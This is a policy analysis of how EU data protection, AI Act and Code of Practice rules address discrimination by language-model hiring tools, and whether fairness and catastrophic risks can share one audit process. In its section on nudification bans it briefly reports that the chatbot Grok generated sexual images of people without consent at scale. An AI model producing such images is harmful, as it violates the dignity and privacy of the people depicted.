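The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. A supermarket could try to avoid the restriction by having a manager approve the ranking. But in 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a ranking that the supermarket routinely follows. The applicant could then contest the result, request meaningful information about how the tool reached it, and ask for a person to review her case. But her right of access covers only her own data, so she couldn't compare her score with those of applicants with German surnames.

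The supermarket would probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment before introducing the tool. The assessment must consider risks to people's rights, which can include discrimination.

The GDPR does much less about the model provider. CDT pointed out that regulators and companies are still working out how the GDPR applies to models, and that the European Data Protection Board wants authorities to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous and therefore not covered. Even a clear answer might not help this applicant, because a model that contains no personal data can still favour applicants with German surnames.

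### The software firm's duties

Sorting job applications is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so Article 9 will require the software firm to manage its tool's risks, including foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. The firm will have to reduce these risks as far as is technically feasible and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

CDT's most important objection concerns the third paragraph of that article. The European Commission's *Article 9* page shows that this paragraph limits the article to risks that the firm can reasonably reduce through "the development or design of the high-risk AI system" or by providing adequate technical information. CDT argues that a bias in the underlying model therefore falls outside the article, because redesigning the hiring tool won't change the model.

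This reading is too pessimistic for some biases. The firm's choice of model is a design decision. The firm could also remove names from CVs before the model reads them, or warn the supermarket about the problem, which would count as technical information. But a CV without a name can still contain hints of ethnic background. Changing models helps only if the new one doesn't have the same fault, and models from different companies often make the same errors. Karvonen and Marks also found that written instructions against bias did not work reliably. If the firm has no reasonable remedy, CDT is right that Article 9 does not cover the risk.

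Article 10 requires the firm to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. CDT goes slightly too far in arguing that this helps only if one company provides both the model and the hiring tool, since the firm can't examine data it never had. If the firm trains the model further on past hiring decisions, it must check those decisions for bias. Even if it does no training of its own, it probably still has to check its testing data.

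Another weakness, according to Meding, is that Article 10 covers the data that goes into a system but not its outputs. The Act deals directly with biased outputs only in systems that keep learning after release, where those outputs might become training data. A firm could therefore assemble a balanced set of test CVs, satisfy Article 10, and still sell a tool that marks down applicants with Turkish surnames. However, the firm's technical documentation must include the metrics it used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", which seem hard to measure without looking at outputs. Technical standards are supposed to settle such details.

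### The supermarket's duties

Under Article 26, the supermarket must follow the software firm's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool. If it has reason to think the tool endangers fundamental rights, it must inform the firm and the authorities and suspend using it. These duties would make it easier for the applicant to sue, because she would know that software had ranked her and because a court could ask for the logs.

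Like other ordinary private employers, the supermarket would not have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6*, that duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page mentions education, healthcare and housing as areas where private companies may provide public services. A bank that scored the same woman for a loan would have to do the assessment. CDT objects that the duty leaves out the vast majority of organisations.

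The supermarket's data protection assessment fills part of this gap, and the Act allows organisations to reuse one assessment in the other. But an assessment by the supermarket would reveal the bias only if someone there thought to test for it. The Act also lets member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

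### What the model provider must share

Article 53 requires the model provider to give the software firm documentation that explains the model's capabilities and limitations and helps the firm meet its own duties. CDT complained that this requirement was too narrow in the third draft of the Code. Providers had to record how they looked for bias in their data, but they didn't have to share that record with customers. They did have to share any further information that customers needed to understand the model, though CDT doubted that providers would without a more specific rule.

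Regulators had somewhat better access to information about the model. Under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office could request a model's documentation on behalf of a national authority checking a high-risk system built by another company. The authority investigating the hiring tool might then learn things about the model that the software firm did not know.

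The Digital Omnibus addresses CDT's complaint better. Article 25 already required the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with its suppliers about the information, technical access and other help it needed. The European Parliament and Council explicitly added suppliers of AI models to this rule and made breaches punishable by fines. The agreement must enable the software firm "to fully comply" with its obligations, so the firm could use this to ask for the results of bias tests, or for enough access to run its own. A small firm may still struggle to get good terms from one of the largest technology companies, and the new rule will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

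None of these provisions clearly requires the model provider to test its model for discrimination. The provider must share what it knows, but if it hasn't run such tests, it has no results to share. Article 55's duty to assess systemic risks could require them, but under the Code it does so only if the provider decides that discrimination is a systemic risk. The drafters' argument is therefore weakest for faults that only the model provider can find or fix.

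### Uses outside the high-risk areas

CDT's broadest objection is that many systems do not count as high-risk. A tool can contain one of the most advanced models and still face almost no duties under the Act because its use is not on the high-risk list. In the recitals of the Omnibus, the lawmakers themselves warn that biased tools for assessing applications for public permits or licences can restrict people's rights, even though such tools may not count as high-risk.

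EU equality law applies regardless of the AI Act's categories. It prohibits racial discrimination in housing and in the supply of goods and services, and sex discrimination in goods and services. But its protection against discrimination based on age, religion, disability or sexual orientation is mostly limited to work. If a private landlord's software rejected an elderly tenant because of her age, the EU equality directives would not help her, and the software might not be subject to the Act's high-risk duties either. Some national laws would protect her, but the drafters can't rely on EU law to do so.

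Another difficulty would arise if the supermarket had never bought a hiring tool and a manager instead pasted the CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asked for a ranking. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The supermarket might then be responsible for managing the risks of a system it knows very little about, although it is debatable whether pasting in CVs changes the system's purpose.

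The amended article requires the original provider to help in such cases by supplying documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use that the manager may never read. Guidance on which systems count as high-risk was also incomplete when the Omnibus came out. According to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission had only draft guidelines in July 2026.

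### Platform law

The Digital Services Act applies to none of the three companies in this case. It would matter if the applicant had found the job through a very large online platform that used the same model to decide which candidates to recommend. CDT notes that the Act can apply to a model provider only if the provider also runs a very large platform or search engine that uses the model.

CDT also cites an early analysis of platforms' first risk reports, which found that the reports focused on users' behavior and paid less attention to risks from the platforms' own algorithms. Reports with this focus could miss biased ranking. Hacker and colleagues argue that platform assessments can replace assessments under the AI Act only if they consider how the model and the platform make each other's risks worse. For example, a slightly biased model might do little harm until a recommendation system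 applied it to millions of people.

The drafters also named the Digital Markets Act, which is even less relevant because, as CDT points out, it does not require companies to assess risks to fundamental rights.

### A later start for the high-risk duties

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before the duties for hiring tools and other listed uses were due to begin. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months late. AI systems in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected.

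Some hiring tools may be exempt for much longer. The duties apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. The postponement extends this existing exemption to another sixteen months of products. According to the recitals, if the software firm sells a single copy of its tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems used by public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

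Replacing the language model inside the tool would probably count as a significant change, and software firms replace models often, so the exemption might not last long. But it gives firms a reason to keep a model they know is biased, since they would have to meet all the high-risk duties if they replaced it with a better one, and none if they left the tool alone.

The delay weakens the drafters' argument considerably. When they published the third draft, they could expect the high-risk duties to apply about a year after the final Code. The Commission can now enforce the rules on models, but the high-risk duties on systems, which were supposed to deal with discrimination, are still a year away. Until then, the rejected applicant has to rely on equality and data protection law. The first review of the Code, probably in mid-2027, would also come too early for anyone to know whether the high-risk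 duties work.

A temporary gap is not a strong reason to list discrimination permanently, but the gap could grow. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems and argues that the EU has only put off the problem. If lawmakers come to agree that the Act demands too much, they may weaken the duties or postpone them again.

### New powers to look for bias

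Other parts of the Omnibus make discrimination easier to find. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, so it is hard to check how a tool treats real applicants from different groups. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers, providers of other AI systems, and providers of models.

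A company may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The model provider could therefore rarely justify using real ethnic data for a test with paired CVs, because invented CVs work well. Permission to use sensitive data is more useful when testing for indirect discrimination, where the result depends on who actually applies.

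But the company that holds the data may not pass it to anyone else. If the supermarket asked applicants about their ethnic origin and found a pattern, it could not send those records to the software firm or the model provider, even if only they could find the cause. It could presumably still report the overall result. The article also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias, so a company can choose not to.

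The Omnibus also makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising many systems whose provider developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as its developer. If the model provider sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would oversee both the tool and the model. Evidence of bias in the tool could then lead the AI Office to ask why the provider had not treated discrimination as a systemic risk. In the supermarket case, the three companies are separate, so a national authority would supervise the software firm and the supermarket, and someone would have to pass its findings to the AI Office.

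The applicant could also ask her national equality body for help. Under the amended Article 77, such bodies can ask the authority that supervises the system for documents that companies keep under the Act, and the authority must get them from the company if necessary. This could solve much of the problem that Galina Meister faced. For now it is of limited use, because the software firm doesn't yet have to produce most of the documents an equality body would want.

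### Banning a use: the case of "nudification"

Lawmakers can respond to a violation of fundamental rights without adding to the Code's list, as they did with "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary pictures into realistic nude images. The chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale on the social network X. Hacker and colleagues call this a nearly perfect example of the risks of building a model into a platform. The Omnibus then added a ban to Article 5 of the Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers child sexual abuse material.

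Under the ban, a company may not sell a system intended to make such images. It also may not sell a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable safeguards. Users break the law only if they set out to make the images.

This approach has an advantage over listing a systemic risk because it applies no matter how advanced the model is. Hacker and colleagues note that older and weaker image models have also been used for nudification, and Article 55 would not apply to those. The ban can still lead to changes in models. The recitals mention cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse requests as possible safeguards, and often only the company that developed the model can do either.

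The ban therefore supports the drafters' view that other parts of the Act can protect fundamental rights. But discrimination in hiring is harder to address with a ban. A realistic nude image of someone who did not consent is wrong whoever made it, and the victim can usually recognise it. An unfairly low score on a CV looks like any other low score, so the discrimination appears only when somebody compares many scores. Discrimination in hiring is also less likely to cause the public outrage that makes lawmakers act quickly.

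A narrower ban might still be possible. Lawmakers could prohibit the sale of hiring tools that repeatedly score CVs differently when only the name has changed, unless the seller has taken reasonable measures to prevent this. They would have to decide how large a difference counts and which tests to use. Such a ban could cover the case of the applicant with the Turkish surname, but it would not work for indirect discrimination, because the same ranking may be lawful for one employer and unlawful for another.

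## Whether one set of model-level rules can serve fairness and catastrophic risk

If the fault in the hiring tool comes from the language model, often only the model provider can repair it. If the provider decided, under the Code's procedure for unlisted risks, that discrimination was a systemic risk of its model, it would have to treat discrimination much as it treats biological weapons, by describing how the harm could occur, testing the model, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and adding safeguards if it is not.

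In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of a group that rates companies' safety frameworks, gives a reason to expect this to work. The chemical industry, aviation and nuclear power deal with very different dangers, yet all have arrived at roughly these steps. Campos adds that each industry has to adapt them, and discrimination would need much more adaptation at some steps than at others.

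### Scenarios and tests

Samwald and colleagues define a scenario broadly enough to include both weapons and discrimination. A weapons scenario might describe someone with basic training in biology who spends several weeks asking a model how to grow and release a known pathogen. It has an attacker, a sequence of steps and a point where the model makes the difference. A discrimination scenario might have no attacker and no single moment of harm: two thousand employers buy hiring tools built on one model, the model scores applicants with Turkish surnames slightly lower, and nobody notices for two years.

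Writing the second scenario would be useful in itself, because the provider would have to state its assumptions about employers, pass marks and human checks. Campos complains that companies rarely publish their scenarios for weapons or hacking, which makes it hard for outsiders to criticise the thresholds that depend on them.

The provider must next estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. For weapons, there are few past cases to learn from. Campos gives the example of a company estimating a 1 to 10 percent chance that someone will misuse its model to kill more than a thousand people. For discrimination, the provider can be fairly sure that some harm will occur, but not of how much. If employers used the model to screen 500,000 qualified applicants with Turkish surnames a year, and it wrongly rejected an extra 2 in every 100, it would harm 10,000 people a year. The provider could estimate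 the rate by testing the model on invented CVs, but would have to guess the number of applicants. The Code accepts rough estimates, including ratings such as "moderate", so the provider does not need a precise figure for either risk.

The Code's testing standards also work well for discrimination. Testers are expected to use large enough samples, control for confounding factors, repeat tests under different conditions, and document how the test differs from real use, all of which a good hiring audit needs. The Code also suggests interviews and community consultations about a model's effects on vulnerable groups. Providers would probably learn more from these about discrimination than about pathogens.

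Tests for weapons risks and tests for fairness would differ. Testers must match both the skills of people who might misuse the model and the conditions in which ordinary customers will use it. A weapons team focuses on misuse, so it wants the most capable version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A fairness team needs the version most employers use, which may be smaller and cheaper, with the kind of instructions an employer would write. The Code's definition of a "model" covers widely used versions as well as the most advanced ones, so a provider could test both without changing the rules.

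### Setting an acceptable level of discrimination

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three capability tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model reaches the second if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, uses a similar scale with two thresholds. Anthropic judged, though not with certainty, that the model had passed the first but not the second.

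Discrimination has no obvious scale of this kind. A model does not become more dangerous just by getting better at ranking CVs. Forecasting when a model will reach the next tier also makes little sense, because no company plans to make its models more biased. The Code allows another criterion for an unlisted risk, but the provider would still have to choose what to measure. Common measures of fairness conflict when the share of applicants who are qualified (the "base rate") differs between groups.

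Suppose a supermarket is hiring warehouse supervisors. Of 100 applicants with German surnames, 60 are qualified. Of 100 with Turkish surnames, 30 are qualified, because more of them have just left school. The hiring tool invites 80 percent of the qualified applicants with German surnames and 20 percent of the unqualified ones. That is 48 qualified and 8 unqualified applicants, so 86 percent of the 56 invited are qualified.

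The supermarket could want the tool to treat the other group equally in at least three senses. The figures are invented.

| Applicants | Invited, out of 100 | Qualified applicants invited | Unqualified applicants invited | Share of those invited who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German surnames | 56 | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| Turkish surnames, equal chances for equally qualified people | 38 | 80% | 20% | 63% |
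| Turkish surnames, equal number of invitations | 56 | 93% | 40% | 50% |
| Turkish surnames, equally reliable invitations | 21 | 60% | 4% | 86% |

If the supermarket gives qualified applicants in both groups the same chance of an interview, it invites far fewer applicants with Turkish surnames, and the ratio of 38 to 56 fails the American four-fifths rule. If it equalises the number of invitations, an unqualified applicant with a Turkish surname is twice as likely to be invited as an unqualified one with a German surname. If it makes an invitation equally good evidence of ability in both groups, a qualified applicant with a Turkish surname has a 60 percent chance of an interview, against 80 percent for a qualified one with a German surname.

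Better engineering would not remove the conflict unless the tool became perfect in some respect. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *T* the share of qualified people the tool invites, and *F* the share of unqualified people it invites. The share of invited people who are qualified is then *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*). If two groups have the same *T* and *F* but different *p*, this share also differs between them, unless the tool never invites an unqualified person. The proportion of each group invited is *pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*, which can be equal for both groups only if *T* equals *F*, and the tool is then no better than drawing lots. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, proved more general results of this kind in 2016.

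A tier such as "no gap above 5 points" would therefore be meaningless until the provider specified the gap. People might choose different measures depending on whether they care most about qualified individuals or want to undo the effects of past disadvantage. The law narrows the supermarket's options, because setting a different pass mark for each ethnic group would usually be direct discrimination. But it does not provide a single fairness score for a model that thousands of employers use.

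The problem is much smaller for direct discrimination. Two CVs that differ only in the surname describe equally qualified people, so there are no base rates to disagree about. A provider could limit the difference in scores between such pairs across a stated range of jobs and instructions, though it would still have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. The conflict between measures is therefore a good argument against using one threshold for all discrimination, but a weak one against setting thresholds at all.

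Equality law creates another difficulty. If a provider declared a small surname bias "acceptable", an employer could not cite that in court to defend rejecting an applicant. The provider would be deciding only whether to release its model, and would need to make that clear to customers.

### Value judgments in weapons tiers

Tiers for catastrophic risks also involve value judgments. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. No scientific finding makes 50 deaths the right threshold, or makes them comparable to $1 billion in damage. The single-incident requirement also matters, because ten thousand unfair rejections by two thousand employers would not meet it, however serious they were together.

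OpenAI's second tier for biological risks measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021. With a 2026 baseline, the same model would appear to add less, because attackers could already get help from other models. The older baseline is more cautious, since it keeps the standard from loosening as AI improves. But it is still a choice, like the choice of a comparison group in a study of bias.

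Safeguards also inconvenience people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic accepts that its filters against hacking will block some harmless requests, and it gives vetted users a less restricted version in some fields. A company that does this is deciding which researchers count as legitimate and how much it is willing to inconvenience them to reduce risk.

Another such choice is how much a company should do when its competitors do less. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's earlier policy committed it to reducing risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the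 pace of development. Even if this argument holds for weapons, it would be a poor excuse for discrimination, because an employer cannot defend an unfair rejection by showing that its competitors are worse.

Almost everyone agrees that fewer successful biological attacks are better, so the dispute is about how much risk to accept and what to give up to reduce it. With discrimination, people can also disagree about which of two outcomes is fairer. Harmful manipulation, which is on the mandatory list, raises a similar problem because people disagree about where legitimate persuasion ends. Anthropic deals with this by measuring something narrower. A model reaches its first manipulation tier if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. A limit on differences in how a model treats paired CVs would be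 a similar simplification.

In its August 2025 assessment of the Code, ALLAI objected to the idea of acceptable tiers, arguing that no systemic risk is acceptable, whether it involves weapons or large-scale discrimination, and that companies should not decide which risks are acceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any release, because no test can show that a risk is zero. ALLAI also proposes, more practically, that a provider releasing a model despite a systemic risk should have to show what public benefit justifies the release, which would make some of the value judgments public.

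CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also noted in July 2025 that providers set their own limits. It thought that requiring them to do so in advance offered some protection, because a company can't then quietly relax its standards just before a launch. The same requirement would be useful for bias, because a company that had already seen its results could choose the measure that made its model look best.

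The Code also requires a provider to decide both whether each systemic risk is acceptable and whether the "overall systemic risk" is. The second requirement is hard to apply to two such different risks, because there is no sensible way to weigh 10,000 unfair rejections against a very small chance of an epidemic. The simplest solution would be to treat the overall risk as acceptable only if every separate risk is, but then the overall judgment would add little.

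### Safeguards

The most common safeguards against weapons stop certain people from getting certain answers. Anthropic sells one model in two forms. Fable 5.1, for general use, blocks some requests in biology and cyber-security, while Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser restrictions. Restricting access in this way would do little against discrimination in hiring, because an honest employer causes the harm by making an ordinary request. The provider could train the model to refuse to rank CVs at all, but it would lose a useful product, and applicants would return to recruiters who may be just as biased.

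Other safeguards in the Code suit both risks. A provider can clean its training data, change how the model behaves, or offer tools that help other companies reduce the risk. For hiring, such a tool might be a set of paired CVs that a software firm could run through the model after writing its own instructions. The provider can also restrict a model's use through its licence, so it could prohibit use in hiring until it had corrected a fault. This would work better on firms that sell hiring tools than on managers who paste CVs into a chatbot.

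Safeguards must also be hard to remove. For weapons risks, testers check whether someone can remove a safeguard by training the model further or by tricking it with prompts. Further training could also undo a correction for bias by accident, for example if a software firm trains the model on past hiring decisions. Testers could use almost the same experiment in both cases, training the model a little more and checking whether the safeguard still works.

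### Outside evaluators and incident reports

Few people could evaluate both risks. The Code requires outside evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk concerned and experience of testing models. A weapons evaluator might be a microbiologist, while a fairness evaluator would need to know statistics, equality law and how employers choose staff. Someone testing for bias against Turkish surnames in Germany would also need to know what German recruiters infer from different names.

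Evaluations for fairness and for catastrophic risk could use many of the same arrangements. Under the Code, evaluation teams should get adequate computing power, relevant information about training and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activity. The Code treats at least 20 business days as suitable for evaluating most risks. Once a provider has built a secure way for outsiders to examine a model's internal workings, fairness evaluators could use it too, for instance to try the correction that Karvonen and Marks applied to open models.

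Test results on discrimination are easier to publish than those on catastrophic risk. A detailed report on how a model helped someone make a pathogen might help the next attacker, but a report on surname bias would mostly help employers and applicants. For independent testing after release, the Code generally lets a provider delay publication by at most 30 business days unless publishing the findings would materially increase the risk, which should rarely be true of findings about bias.

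The exemption for models "similar to, or safer than" an earlier one would cause more trouble. The earlier model can be one that was on the market before the Code came out, provided there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This is fairly sensible for weapons, since older models are usually less capable. But an older model may be more biased than a new one, as GPT-3.5 was in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. A provider could skip the outside evaluation by showing that its new model was no worse than the old one, and still release a model that treated applicants unfairly. ALLAI also criticises the exemption, arguing that similar models can pose different risks depending on who uses them and how.

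Serious-incident reporting already covers both kinds of harm. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber-security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. It must describe the affected group and the chain of events, and later analyse the root cause. Each deadline runs only from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A hospital will notice quickly if its computers stop working, but discrimination will be reported only if software firms or employers compare outcomes across groups and send the provider the results.

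### The signatories' frameworks

Anthropic does not treat discrimination as a systemic risk in its public framework. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet California's new law and other requirements. Anthropic described the framework as covering cyber-attacks, weapons, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. A later Anthropic summary adds harmful manipulation, the remaining risk on the Code's mandatory list. The company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy is narrower. Version 3.0 limited it to catastrophic risks and left other concerns to Anthropic's usage policy and its research on social effects. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has applied since July.

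Anthropic does test for bias outside these frameworks. The September system card includes BBQ results in a chapter on general safeguards, alongside tests of political even-handedness and election questions. Mythos 5.1 chose "unknown" on every BBQ question that lacked the necessary information, and its bias scores were close to zero. The BBQ section gives no score at which Anthropic would have delayed the release, and BBQ is a poor guide to how a model will rank CVs. By contrast, the company does have tiers for manipulation. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range for the second tier, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets.

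OpenAI's framework also covers only the four listed risks and does not mention discrimination. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and presented it as a response to both the Code and California's law. The framework's definition of systemic risk is not strictly limited to mass deaths and major financial damage, so OpenAI could add discrimination later. The company has published BBQ results elsewhere, including in its 2025 system card for GPT-5.

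OpenAI says it is still at an early stage in assessing manipulation risk and has not set out tiers for it. It believes that many of the harms are best handled by monitoring systems after release rather than testing models beforehand. Model providers made much the same argument for taking discrimination off the list. Because manipulation stayed on the list, OpenAI has to explain its approach publicly and keep working on it. Listing a risk that is hard to measure can therefore have some effect even before good tests exist.

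Google DeepMind's framework has thresholds for weapons, hacking and automated AI research, and an exploratory one for harmful manipulation, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). It has no threshold for discrimination either, although Google publishes bias results for its models separately. Less is known about Mistral AI, the French company that also signed the Code. A signatory has to publish a summary of its framework only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so outsiders may never learn how some signatories handled discrimination. CSET criticised this limited transparency when the Code came out.

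The similarity of the companies' public frameworks suggests that the mandatory list strongly influences which risks they cover. They may still all have considered discrimination and rejected it for good reasons, which they would have had to explain to the AI Office in confidential reports. Campos says that before the list existed, companies chose their own risks, and only some included persuasion or hacking. As recently as November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) described Anthropic as naming weapons and automated AI research as its most pressing risks and hacking as an emerging one. Anthropic and OpenAI now both cover the four risks on the mandatory list. METR (2025), which tests advanced models, published an example framework that starts from these four and leaves room for others specific to the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both left discrimination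 out, as critics of the third draft predicted.

The AI Office has left some room for social risks in its own work. Its 2025 tender for technical help with evaluations included a part on "sociotechnical" risks, alongside parts on the four listed risks. The contractor could use that part to study discrimination, but the heading is broad enough that the money could go to other topics.

### Approaches outside the EU

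In July 2024 the US standards agency NIST published a profile of generative AI that covers both kinds of risk. Its twelve risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "harmful bias or homogenization", which includes the tendency of widely shared models to produce uniform results. NIST could combine them easily because the profile is voluntary and suggests actions for each risk without requiring a company to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The profile therefore shows that both risks can be listed together, but it doesn't show that a single test for release could cover them.

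The combination also proved politically vulnerable. The profile supplements NIST's general guide, the AI Risk Management Framework. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, a list that did not include weapons.

Britain separated the two subjects in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyber-attacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Equality law still applies to British employers, but bias is no longer a priority for the government's best-equipped team for testing advanced models.

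California has separate rules for catastrophic risk and discrimination. Its law on advanced models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion follow this law. Discrimination by hiring software falls under state civil rights rules, which California updated in 2025 to cover automated decisions explicitly. This resembles the division the Code's drafters described, except that California's hiring rules already apply.

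The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by about a hundred experts under Yoshua Bengio, has also narrowed its scope. The January 2025 edition had a separate section on bias among the ways AI can malfunction, alongside unreliability and loss of control. The 2026 edition has no such section because it concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It did not find that bias had become harmless. Bengio also helped lead the work on the Code's safety chapter, so the two documents are not fully independent evidence of expert opinion.

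### Arguments for and against shared audits

The best argument for a shared process is that fairness researchers need better access to closed models, which they usually have to test from the outside, as any customer could. Creating a second set of access rules, records and incident channels for them would be wasteful. The Code's catalogue of capabilities and tendencies is already useful for organising tests for both fairness and catastrophic risk. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), for example, compares existing benchmarks with the whole catalogue, which includes discriminatory bias.

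Microsoft's point about scarce safety staff is reasonable for the managers who decide whether to release a model and for the AI Office staff who must read every report. It is less convincing for testers, because a microbiologist would not be asked to audit hiring tools. Sending a model tens of thousands of invented CVs is also cheap compared with testing whether novices can carry out laboratory work with its help.

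Hugging Face made the opposite complaint about the first draft. It feared that work on speculative risks would leave too few resources for better-evidenced ones, or that companies would handle the better-evidenced risks badly by looking only at the model and ignoring its context. The second concern counts both for and against listing discrimination. A provider that had to produce a bias score for every model might run the BBQ benchmark, report a figure near zero, and investigate no further. A shared procedure would be worse than none if it gave employers false confidence in such a score.

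A stronger reason to keep the two apart is that fairness rules are open to political attack. Fortune (2025) reported that American AI companies faced new procurement rules from the Trump administration, and that accusations of bias could become a serious business risk. These accusations are often about political opinions rather than discrimination by applicants' surnames, but both are called bias. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes political even-handedness as the "lens" through which Anthropic trains and evaluates Claude for bias. If one audit covered both hiring bias and biological weapons, a campaign against the first could weaken support for the second. Britain's institute kept its work on weapons partly by giving up any claim to judge bias.

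Separating the rules also makes a fairness audit politically easier to abolish, because it stands alone. Separation works only if the separate rules can be enforced. Anthropic has proposed a US federal system for catastrophic risks that would leave state law on other subjects in place. A similar division in the EU would require someone other than the AI Office's catastrophic-risk staff to have the power to make model providers test for discrimination, and nobody clearly has that power now.

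Providers could use the same secure access, documentation and incident channel for fairness and catastrophic risk, while different experts run the tests and apply different standards of acceptability. The Code already allows most of this for a risk that a provider identifies itself. But if discrimination returned to the mandatory list, the AI Office would also have to change the rule on capability tiers and decide what happens after a bad result. A model that could help a novice start an epidemic may have to stay off the market, whereas a model that scores surnames unequally could often go on sale with a ban on hiring uses and a deadline for fixing the fault.
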